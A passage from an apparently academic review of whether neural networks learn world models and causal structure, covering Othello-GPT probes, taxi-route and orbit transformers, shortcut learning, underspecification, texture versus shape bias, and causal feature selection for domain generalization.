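Liu's last experiment used a nonlinear system and small recurrent networks that all received both s and e as input. Some networks learned to predict both variables, while others, which Liu calls "grounded", learned to predict only s. Liu then changed the environment by tripling the rate at which e returns to its average and doubling the size of its noise. The median error grew by a factor of 1.82 in the networks that predicted both variables and did not change in the grounded ones (a factor of 1.00). Liu takes this as evidence that representing the environment makes a network fragile.

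The change in noise could explain most of the difference. The variances of the noise in s and e are proportional to 0.09 and 0.04, and doubling the size of the environment's noise raises the second figure to 0.16. Even a perfect predictor's squared error on both variables would therefore grow from 0.13 to 0.25, a factor of 1.92, while its error on s alone would stay the same because the noise in s did not change. If Liu scored each network on the variables it had learned to predict, as seems likely, the two groups' errors would differ in this way whatever the networks represented internally. Scoring both groups on s alone would be a fair comparison.

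The evidence from inside these networks is weak too. Liu counted a network as dominated by the environment if the strongest correlation between any hidden unit and e exceeded the strongest correlation between any hidden unit and s. This was true of 55 percent of the networks that predicted both variables and 24 percent of the grounded ones, but the two correlations were almost equal in nearly every network. When Liu required the correlation with e to be at least 5 percent stronger, only 1 of 51 networks in the first group and none of 49 in the second met the criterion.

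A weaker version of Liu's claim is still convincing. Nothing in a stream of observations marks some variables as the system and others as the environment, so a network with limited capacity will keep whatever information most reduces its loss, which may not be what the modeller cares about. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this, because in their setting the labels determine which factors the network must keep.

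## Sequence models and the rules that generated their data

Researchers can check what a network has learned more easily when the data come from games, street maps or simulated planets than from photographs, because they know every rule that produced the data. In most of these experiments the input also determines the state of the system, as a list of moves determines the position on a board. Those experiments have no hidden cause like the patients' trait in the drug records, so if a network doesn't learn the rules, missing information usually isn't the reason.

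### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. It received the 60 playable squares as unrelated words, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02 percent when the training games left out one of the four possible opening moves.

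A small nonlinear probe recovered the contents of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 percent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes did poorly because the network represents discs as "mine" and "yours", not as black and white, and which colour is "mine" changes with every move. A linear probe that classified squares as mine, yours or empty was correct on up to 99.6 percent of them.

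Probing alone would not show that the network uses the board, so Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output showed one disc flipped. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, whereas the predictions from before the edit would have averaged 2.68 against the same moves. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a vector to each layer's activations. This is good evidence for the third claim in the earlier list, that overwriting a factor inside the network changes the output as setting the real factor would.

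The board is only part of the explanation, though. From the middle of the game onward, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete, correct board first appeared. Late in a game most squares are full and most empty ones are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also found decodable boards in all seven language models they trained on the game.

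### Learning which tokens depend on which

Transformers use attention, in which each position in a sequence takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that training can set these weights to match the dependencies that generated the data.

In their task, a fixed graph assigns each position in a sequence at most one "parent" among the earlier positions. The parent's symbol determines the probabilities of its child's symbol. These probabilities are the same throughout a sequence but change from one sequence to the next. The last symbol is random, and the network must predict what a child of that symbol would be. It can do this by finding all earlier parents with the same symbol and counting the symbols of their children, but only if it has learned which position is the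 parent of which.

The proof concerns a simplified transformer with two attention layers. Training makes each position in the first layer put nearly all its attention on its parent, and the second layer then counts. Attention concentrates on the parent because the training signal for each attention weight depends on how much the earlier symbol reveals about the later one, measured by a form of mutual information. If position 1 influences position 2, and position 2 influences position 3, then the second symbol reveals more about the third than the first symbol does about the third, since information can only be lost along the way. The trained network also predicts well when the probabilities are unlike any used in training.

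The simplified network has most of its weights fixed at zero and trains one layer after the other. In experiments with several parents per position, ordinary training produced a separate attention unit for each parent, but the proof does not cover that case.

"Causal structure" means less here than it does in a structural causal model that supports interventions. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which of two symbols influenced the other. The direction comes from the set-up, in which parents always come first and attention covers only earlier positions. Nichani and colleagues compare the process to the Chow–Liu algorithm, a classic method for fitting a tree to correlated variables, with the order known in advance. The task also has no hidden common causes. If each sequence recorded a barometer reading followed by the weather, but never the air pressure, the same learning process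 would make the reading the storm's parent. That structure would be useful for forecasting, but it would wrongly imply that moving the barometer's needle changes the weather.

### Sequences that reach the same state

A network can predict legal moves nearly all the time without representing the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that always gives every column the same probability uses no information about the board, yet its predictions are legal in more than 99 percent of states, because columns are rarely full.

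Longer continuations reveal the difference. If the world has a finite number of states and each token leads from one state to another, two states are the same exactly when they permit the same future sequences. This is the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem of the 1950s, and it leads to two tests:

- In the compression test, two different sequences lead to the same state, so the model should accept the same continuations after both.
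- In the distinction test, two sequences lead to different states, so some continuations are valid after only one of them, and the model should separate the two sequences in the same way.

A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives each token in it a probability above a threshold, here 1 percent.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, but no map. They trained one model on shortest paths, another on shortest paths calculated with randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. All three models almost always predicted a legal next turn, and 97 percent of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest.

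They then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one and let the model continue. A valid route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Intersection decoded by a probe | Compression score | Valid routes without detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
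| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

A single detour seems to have been enough to make most of the shortest-path model's routes fail. Its training sequences averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of routes, and about a third failed. A driver with a map would work out a new route after a wrong turn, but the model's training data had no examples of this because shortest paths contain no wrong turns. The data did include the streets needed for a new route, scattered over millions of other routes, but training on shortest paths did little to make the model combine them into a map that worked from anywhere.

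Random walks include every kind of turn, and the model trained on them handled detours well. Its compression score was only 0.50, but the test is very strict. For each pair of sequences, it samples 30 continuations of one and counts the pair as a failure if the model rejects even one token of any continuation after the other sequence. If the continuations were 30 turns long and errors were independent, a model that rejected one turn in 1,300 would fail half the pairs. When the researchers looked only one turn ahead, the model scored 100 percent.

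The random-walk model's errors seem to follow a pattern. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the model's routes, adding a false street only when a route could not be followed on the real map. The result had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. For comparison, they corrupted correct routes at random, at the model's error rate, and the map reconstructed from these was much closer to Manhattan. Despite these errors, the model completed nearly all its routes when half its turns were detours.

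### Random games, expert games and an adversary

The Othello models differed even more. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on games from human championships. The compression score was 0.98 for the first and 0.00 for the second. With detours at 10 percent of moves, the network trained on random games still completed 97 percent of games legally, compared with 5 percent for the network trained on championship games.

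Random games are better training data for learning the rules. Only the set of legal moves can be predicted about the next random move, so minimizing the loss requires learning exactly what the tests measure. Experts avoid bad moves, so a network that predicts expert play perfectly should give many legal moves almost no probability. Some low scores on the distinction test may therefore reflect accurate prediction of expert play. This doesn't explain the detour results, where the network chose illegal moves.

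The two training sets also differed in size, with 20 million random games but only about 112,000 championship games, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. The taxi data have the same problem to a lesser degree, with 91 million random walks and 2.9 million shortest paths. But the second taxi model trained on 31 million routes, over ten times as many as the first, and handled detours no better, which suggests that the amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference.

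In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) turned the idea of a detour into an attack. They trained 24 transformers on random and high-quality chess games, using datasets of several sizes. An adversary then played White against each network, making only legal moves. In its strongest version, it chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. One illegal reply proves that the network has not learned the rules completely, so this test does not require a probability threshold.

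None of the 24 networks withstood the attack, although the data and training method made a large difference. Balogh and Jelasity also tried an adversary that chose moves to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the network's replies depended on the decoded board, this adversary should also have made the replies worse. They conclude that in most of their models the decoded board plays no causal role in predicting the next move. This conflicts with the Othello editing experiments, and the difference may be due to the game, the probes (theirs read only the last layer) or their indirect test. Finding a decodable board in one network does not guarantee that another network uses its own.

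### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues used a solar system instead of the board. They applied the inductive bias probe described earlier, which briefly trains a network on invented tasks and then scores how far it treats inputs in the same state alike and inputs in different states differently. For planets, whose state consists of continuous quantities, they compared the network's answers with those of a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

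The network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of planets' coordinates at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance in planets' positions (R² above 0.9999). But after brief further training on simple functions of the Newtonian state, its outputs were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in similar states.

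Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the model that received the true state.

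The transformer may have failed partly because it was not given the planets' masses, which the comparison model received. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but gravity accelerates light and heavy planets equally, so a planet's orbit gives almost no information about its mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including the correct force at two points of each test orbit in the training data, from which the transformer could infer the missing constant.

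Two other failures are harder to explain away. One experiment rescaled the forces within each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the masses, but the predictions for our solar system were still poor. Another trained a new network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses orbiting a common centre. The masses do affect the visible motion here, yet the recovered law was m₁/eʳ.

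### Different boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two worlds with a finite number of states, Othello and what they call a lattice. The lattice is a line of up to five positions, and each token moves a marker left or right or leaves it in place. All the networks predicted legal lattice moves perfectly and legal Othello moves more than 99 percent of the time. The table gives some of the networks' probe scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

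| Network | Lattice: same state treated alike | Lattice: different states separated | Othello: same state treated alike | Othello: different states separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

LSTMs and Mamba-2 keep a running summary of the sequence and update it at each token, while a transformer can attend to every earlier token. The transformer did worst on the lattice. Training on Othello made it no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at distinguishing different ones.

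The networks seem to group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's separation score was 0.63 for pairs of different boards with different legal moves, but 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. All five types of network tested showed a gap in the same direction, on both the lattice and Othello. When a network trained to reconstruct the board made a mistake, the board it produced often had exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

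The training objective favors this because the loss at each step depends only on the prediction of the next move. A network can therefore ignore any feature of the board that doesn't affect that move. A transformer also doesn't need to store such features for later, because it can process the whole list of moves again at the next step. This explanation fits the finding that Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves before it computes the complete board.

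A network trained on random Othello games passes the compression test, while similar networks do poorly on the probe. These results are compatible because a network can pass the compression test just by computing legal moves correctly, whatever method it uses. The probe gives the network labels unrelated to legality and measures what it relies on to predict them.

The probe's Othello scores also come from a narrow test. To stop a network from recognising states by the set of moves played, the researchers used 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders. The scores also depend on the amount of further training. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer treated identical boards more alike (0.86) but separated different ones poorly (0.36). With 500 examples, it treated identical boards less alike than it did with 10 (0.58) but separated different ones better (0.85).

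Training on the game did help with new tasks that depend on the board. It raised the transformer's accuracy at judging whether black or white had more discs from 75 to 96 percent. So the network had learned something useful about the whole board, even if it didn't generalise by board when the labels were random.

### Three changes to the orbit model

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit model's failure on its design. They changed three things.

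The first was how the network receives positions. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe of the released model could recover a bin's position from its learned vector with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit became a blurred cloud, making distances hard to compute and forces harder still. In simulations with simple waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Entering coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the problem.

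Continuous coordinates create a different problem. When the network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes part of the next input, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. The second change was to add random noise to the input positions during training, so that the network learns to recover from slightly wrong ones. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every size of dataset. Without noise, bins could give better predictions when there was plenty of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had preferred them.

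These two changes improved prediction, but the network still did not learn Newton's law. With a context of 100 positions, Liu and colleagues could decode the shape and orientation of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the force. They call this a Keplerian model, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force. Such a network can fit a curve to the past positions and continue along it.

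The third change was to let the network see only the current position and the one before it. Two points aren't enough to fit an ellipse by geometry alone, but they are enough for Newtonian mechanics if the strength of the star's gravity is known. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms extend the planet's path in a straight line at constant speed, and the last adds the effect of gravity. Take a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the star's gravity produces an acceleration of 1/r² toward it, with Δt = 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987), the straight line leads to (1.0199, 0.1987). The acceleration is (−1, 0), and adding it multiplied by Δt² = 0.04 moves the prediction to (0.9799, 0.1987), close to the true position of (0.9801, 0.1987). To improve on the straight line,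 the network has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force for a planet of fixed mass.

With this two-position context, R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. At intermediate context lengths, the network shifted gradually from one kind of representation to the other.

### What the orbit dispute settles

The reply shows that a general-purpose transformer can form an accurate, decodable representation of force from observational data alone. It also identifies a defect in the original model, which received positions as thousands of unrelated tokens, making learning much harder.

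Liu and colleagues simulated a much easier world, so their result doesn't show that the three changes would have made the original experiment succeed. Their simulations contain one planet and a star whose gravity always has the same strength, so the acceleration depends only on position. In the earlier data, the star's mass varied between half and five times the sun's. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so they are not enough to work out how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls. A network restricted to two positions could not have predicted those orbits accurately, because it would have needed at least a third.

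The evidence is also weaker because Liu and colleagues used only linear probes. They did not edit the force representation to see whether predictions changed as they should, and they did not repeat the inductive bias probe or the training on forces. Their result supports the claim that the force is decodable, but the original criticism was about how the network generalises to new tasks.

The researchers also chose a context of two positions because they already knew that, under Newton's law, two positions are enough to predict the next. This is far less help than giving the network the law, but someone studying an unknown system would not know how much history to remove. Choosing the context length by prediction error would have led to the wrong choice, since the networks with longer contexts, which represented the ellipse, predicted future positions more accurately. A longer history averages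 out errors in individual positions.

Both representations fit the training data, because continuing the ellipse and computing the force give the same path on an undisturbed orbit, just as ink colour and shape gave the same labels for the coloured digits. Their predictions would differ after an intervention. If a collision suddenly changed the planet's velocity, the force-based rule would need only two positions recorded afterwards, but a single ellipse fitted to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Even that network would fail if the star's mass doubled, because its input contains no information about the mass.

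### The roles of architecture and training data

The lattice results and the orbit dispute both suggest that networks learn step-by-step rules more easily when their design forces them to work step by step. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) offers a reason. Recurrent networks apply the same update at every token, so what they learn about one step carries over to sequences of any length. For a marker moving along a line, learning that one update is enough to learn the whole rule. Transformers tend to learn separate solutions for different lengths.

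The training objective also matters. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes to predict the cube's state as well as the next action. Adding state prediction made the state easier to decode from the network, and made the network easier to steer by editing its representation of the state. It also led to larger gains from later training by trial and error, especially on harder cubes. The extra task requires knowing the states in advance, so it is more useful for building a world model than for discovering one.

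Even networks with a separate component for predicting the next state may not learn the true dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied three such systems that control simulated objects, including a swinging pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. They compared the internal state each system predicted many steps ahead with the one it computed from the actual observations. Systems that learned from images could earn high rewards even though these predictions were inaccurate within a few steps.

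In one of them, TD-MPC2, other components trained on the reward compensated for the poor predictions. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed those components and planned with the predicted dynamics alone, performance on the pendulum and the cart dropped sharply. Versions that received the true positions and velocities instead of images had learned more accurate dynamics and did as well without those components as with them. Much of the difficulty was in estimating velocity from images, because a short sequence of frames contains it only indirectly.

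## Failures on altered data and in new settings

The taxi-route models failed after detours consisting of random legal turns. Image classifiers and models of patient records also fail under changes that no attacker designed, such as an unfamiliar background or a new hospital. Two explanations of these failures, shortcut learning and underspecification, have different implications for what a network has learned.

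### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the idea with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The stars are also larger. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels, or location therefore all fit the data.

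The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When location no longer indicated the class, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned to classify by location. Nothing in the training data showed that people intended it to use shape instead. The choice of architecture can affect which rule a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

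Larger networks behave in similar ways. Some recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze were telling the paints apart by smell.

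In the stars and moons case, shape alone identifies every star, so a network loses no accuracy by ignoring location. In the pneumonia case, an X-ray can be ambiguous, and knowing the hospital's pneumonia rate then improves the prediction. Even an ideal learner would therefore use the token if its only goal were accuracy at the original hospitals.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) separate these two kinds of failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a failure structural when the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the misleading feature. Their example is a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks improve accuracy because a doctor's judgement may draw on information that the photograph lacks, but they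 will be missing if the network is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

In the other kind of failure, a better rule would have been just as accurate on the training distribution, but training did not select it. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data. Such models may behave very differently in other settings.

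To test for underspecification, they train the same architecture on the same data several times, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the starting parameters. They check that the copies are equally accurate on held-out data, then apply stress tests, such as adding noise to images or comparing accuracy across groups of patients. If every model that did well on the training data had to use a misleading feature, all the copies should fail in the same way. Instead, the copies performed differently on the stress tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

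If one copy of a network passes a stress test that another fails, the data and the architecture allowed the better solution, so the other's failure is weak evidence about what such networks can learn.

Agreement between networks that differ only in their random seed is harder to interpret, because it can result from a shared inductive bias. Such a bias led all five coloured-digit networks to use ink colour, so changing the seed would not have revealed that the task was underspecified.

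### Filtering out fine detail

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked why convolutional networks classify new images so well but are so vulnerable to adversarial examples. They suspected that the networks rely on superficial statistics that training and test images share. To test this, they altered those statistics while keeping the objects recognisable.

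Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Jo and Bengio made one version of each dataset that kept only the lower frequencies, and another that removed the same randomly chosen tenth of all frequencies from every image. They trained networks on each version and tested each network on every version. The table shows the error rates of a 200-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

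| Trained on | Tested on ordinary images | Tested on low frequencies only | Tested with random frequencies missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low frequencies only | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random frequencies missing | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

Without the fine detail, the ordinary network's error rose from 5.2 to 23.4 percent. On photographs of house numbers it rose less, from 1.9 to 8.3 percent. A 92-layer network did almost as badly, so extra depth helped little.

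The top two rows are an example of underspecification across training sets. The two networks are nearly equally accurate on ordinary photographs, so fine detail is almost unnecessary for the task. But the network trained with fine detail came to depend on it.

Jo and Bengio's results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that such networks learn surface regularities and not high-level concepts. Guessing would give an error of 90 percent, so most of what the ordinary network had learned still worked on the filtered images. The object itself also causes the fine detail, whereas grass only happens to appear with cows. An animal's fur produces fine detail in a photograph just as its body produces an outline, and the filter removes the detail but keeps the outline.

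Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap. Jo and Bengio doubt that this helped the networks learn concepts, and suggest that some other alteration would open a new gap. They may be right, but if closing a gap is never evidence that a network has learned concepts, the test can only provide evidence that it hasn't. They also used a single random seed, and D'Amour and colleagues' findings suggest that error rates on altered images could vary considerably between copies trained with different seeds.

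### Encoding the object but following the background

A network that misclassifies cows on beaches might have learned nothing about cows, or it might have learned about them but given the background too much weight. Retraining only the last layer helps to tell these two cases apart.

In a typical classifier, the last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that changing these weights is enough to deal with a misleading cue. As Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) describe the method in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, researchers train a network in the ordinary way, freeze every layer except the last, and refit the last layer on a small dataset in which each combination of class and cue is equally common.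 Accuracy then rises on the groups where it was worst, such as objects against unusual backgrounds. Since the earlier layers have not changed, they must already have carried information about the object.

A simplified case shows how much the last layer alone can do. Let y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with the two equally common. Suppose the layer below the last provides two numbers:

- o reflects the animal's appearance and equals y plus normal noise of variance 1.
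- b is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it equals y in 95 percent of the training images.

If o and b are independent for a given animal, minimising cross-entropy gives the score 2o + 2.94b, where 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05). The network labels an animal a cow when the score is positive. It correctly labels 99 percent of cows on grass but only 32 percent of cows on sand. In a balanced dataset b carries no information about y, so refitting the network on one gives the score 2o, which correctly labels 84 percent of cows on either background.

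Refitting does not change the weight on the animal's appearance. The original network encoded the animal and used it, but on sand the background usually outweighed it. Refitting lowers accuracy on the original distribution from 96 to 84 percent, so the background was a structural shortcut in D'Amour and colleagues' sense.

So a network can fail on unusual backgrounds even though the object can be decoded from its activations. Of the five claims set out earlier, this failure bears on the one about how the network uses a factor, not the one about whether the factor is decodable.

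The evidence from refitting the last layer is also limited because refitting amounts to fitting a linear probe, and a probe can find information that the network itself never used. The balanced dataset also supplies information that the network lacked, because someone had to decide that the background was the cue to ignore and then label it. Le and colleagues examined the method on realistic medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing groups but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. One possible reason is that the earlier layers mix the object and the cue in ways that no set of last-layer weights can separate.

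### Texture and shape

A well-known 2019 experiment seemed to show that convolutional networks classify objects by their surface texture. A team led by Geirhos used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People tended to name the object that matched the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet tended to name the one that matched the texture. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the conclusion in their 2020 survey, writing that networks rely strongly on texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape.

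Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the design of the experiment produced much of this result:

- The added "texture" contained more than texture. It also carried colour and fragments of the second object's outline, so a network that responded to these fragments would have seemed to prefer texture.
- The texture covered the whole picture, including the background. Convolutional networks add up evidence from every part of an image. If elephant skin fills all 49 cells of a grid while the cat's outline crosses only 15, the elephant has an advantage even in a network that gives both cues equal weight in each cell.
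- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes of the objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

The experiment also made the network choose between two conflicting cues. The result shows which cue the network follows when both are present, but not how much accuracy it would lose without one of them.

Burgert and colleagues measured that loss directly. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. They cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt its overall shape. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

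| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

After basic training, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. A modern training procedure greatly reduced this reliance without changing the architecture.

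The comparison between cues is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because the treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18 percent of the shape information. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. The basic ResNet-50 lost 20 percent of its accuracy when texture was weakened, compared with 2 percent for people, so it still depends on texture more than people do. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that convolutional networks ignore shape, but weaker evidence that texture matters little to them.

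The training data also influence which cue a network uses. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied more on colour when trained on medical images. It relied more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing estates differ more in texture than in outline.

Many researchers still assume that neural networks are biased towards texture. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) treat this as established in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, but their results show that relying more on shape does not always improve accuracy. They compared a standard network with one whose filters covered a wider area, which encourages the use of shape, and retrained only the last layer of each. The network with wider filters was 3.1 percentage points more accurate on sketches but 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds.

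A network that relies on shape shows no more knowledge of causal structure than one that relies on texture. A dog's breed affects both its outline and its coat, so both cues are effects of the label. Texture becomes a shortcut only when it no longer predicts the label in the new setting, as in sketches.

### Why causal predictors should survive a shift

If misleading correlations cause failures in new settings, a natural remedy is to predict only from the direct causes of the target. The argument for this starts from the target's own mechanism. Suppose Y := f(PA, U), with the noise U independent of the direct causes PA. Then

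P(Y ≤ y | PA = x) = P(f(x, U) ≤ y)

The right-hand side depends only on the mechanism f and the distribution of the noise U. Interventions on other variables may change how often each value x occurs, but if they leave f and U unchanged, the relation between the causes and the target Y stays the same. The relation between Y and its effects can change, because an intervention on an effect can break its link to Y.

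A stronger result is that the predictor based on the direct causes of Y has the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. A linear predictor that gives weight to an effect of Y can then be arbitrarily wrong, because an intervention can change the effect by any amount without changing Y.

Both results require that the features include every direct cause of Y and that the mechanism for Y is the same in the old and new settings. Neither implies that a causal predictor is accurate. For example, someone's education may affect their risk of diabetes in the same way everywhere and still be a weak predictor of whether they have it.

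### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the remedy on 16 tasks with tabular data, where each row describes something such as a person or a hospital stay. The tasks covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on data from some groups or places ("domains") and tested them on those domains and on others.

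They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature "causal" if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also included those with a plausible but uncertain effect on the target, and those that may both affect the target and be affected by it. They called a feature "anti-causal" if the target almost certainly affects it.

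One task was to predict whether someone had been diagnosed with diabetes. The causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis often leads people to change their habits. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, since diabetes makes them more likely.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature had the best accuracy in the original domain and in the new one, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used the causal features came last. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal features always improved accuracy in the new domain. Algorithms designed to find relationships that hold across several training domains did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features.

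The narrow causal sets were at a disadvantage. For predicting deaths in hospital, the set contained only 5 of 7,491 features, and in seven tasks the models with causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome. The arguably causal sets allow a fairer comparison. With these sets, accuracy dropped between domains by about as much as with all features in 15 of the 16 tasks. The models with all features were more accurate mainly because they had more information, not because they were more stable. This still counts against restricting models to causal features, which was supposed to make them more stable in return for the lost information.

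To check whether misclassified features could explain the result, Nastl and Hardt added or removed single features and tried 500 random subsets per task. Only one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly, produced clear exceptions. Accuracy in the new domain improved when they removed the feature that recorded which skill the question tested, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

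They dispute that such datasets meet the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself. They also note that causal effects themselves can vary from place to place, citing studies in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

### The reply: which features were stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reexamined three of the tasks where causal features had done worst, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relationship with the target changed between domains. This relationship had changed the most for many of the "causal" features, including place of birth and race in the task of predicting income. It had hardly changed for many of the other features. A model with all the features could therefore use stable information that the causal model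 lacked.

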